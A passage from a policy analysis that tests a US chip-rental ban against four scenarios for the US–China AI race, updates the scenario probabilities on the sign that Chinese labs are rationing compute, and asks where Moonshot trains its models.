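| Factory lead | China, 6 months | China, 3 months |
| Open road | America, 21 months | America, 22 months |
| Idle lead | America, 3 months | America, 4 months |

The ban does not change who leads in any of the four futures. It helps most in "Factory lead", where it halves China's advantage, but to get ahead there the United States would also have to cut more than three months from its own adoption time. It achieves little in the two futures with a long lag. American cloud companies also lose customers, Huawei gains some, and Beijing may retaliate. Because the lag is short today, the adviser could reasonably recommend the ban on these numbers, with a clause requiring Congress to review it if the lag passes nine months. The adviser should also recommend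 measures that help in all four futures, such as faster repair of vulnerable software. Frelinger and Mueller build their whole strategy on that principle.

The signs also have to bear on the decision. Suppose the adviser starts by giving each of the four futures a 25 per cent chance, and Chinese laboratories begin rationing in mid-2027. The adviser thinks this would happen 60 per cent of the time in "Rented parity", 40 per cent in "Open road" and 20 per cent in each of the others. The chances become 43, 29, 14 and 14 per cent. The probability that America adopts faster rises from 50 to 71 per cent, but the probability of a short lag rises only from 50 to 57. The value of the ban depends mainly on the lag, so the adviser learns rather little from the rationing about how to vote. Results on secret tests would be more useful for that.

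The grid also leaves out a stall, a serious accident and an agreement with China, and the adviser should test the ban against at least one of them. After an accident, for example, Washington might want Beijing's help and be willing to lift the ban in return. A ban that the president could lift would then be more useful than one that only Congress could repeal.

The result depends most on why the lag is short. If Chinese laboratories keep up through better methods rather than rented chips, the three months that the ban adds could shrink to almost nothing. The Financial Times report about training in South-East Asia concerned Alibaba and ByteDance, but the three-month lag is for a model from Moonshot. The adviser should find out where Moonshot trains its models before counting on the ban.
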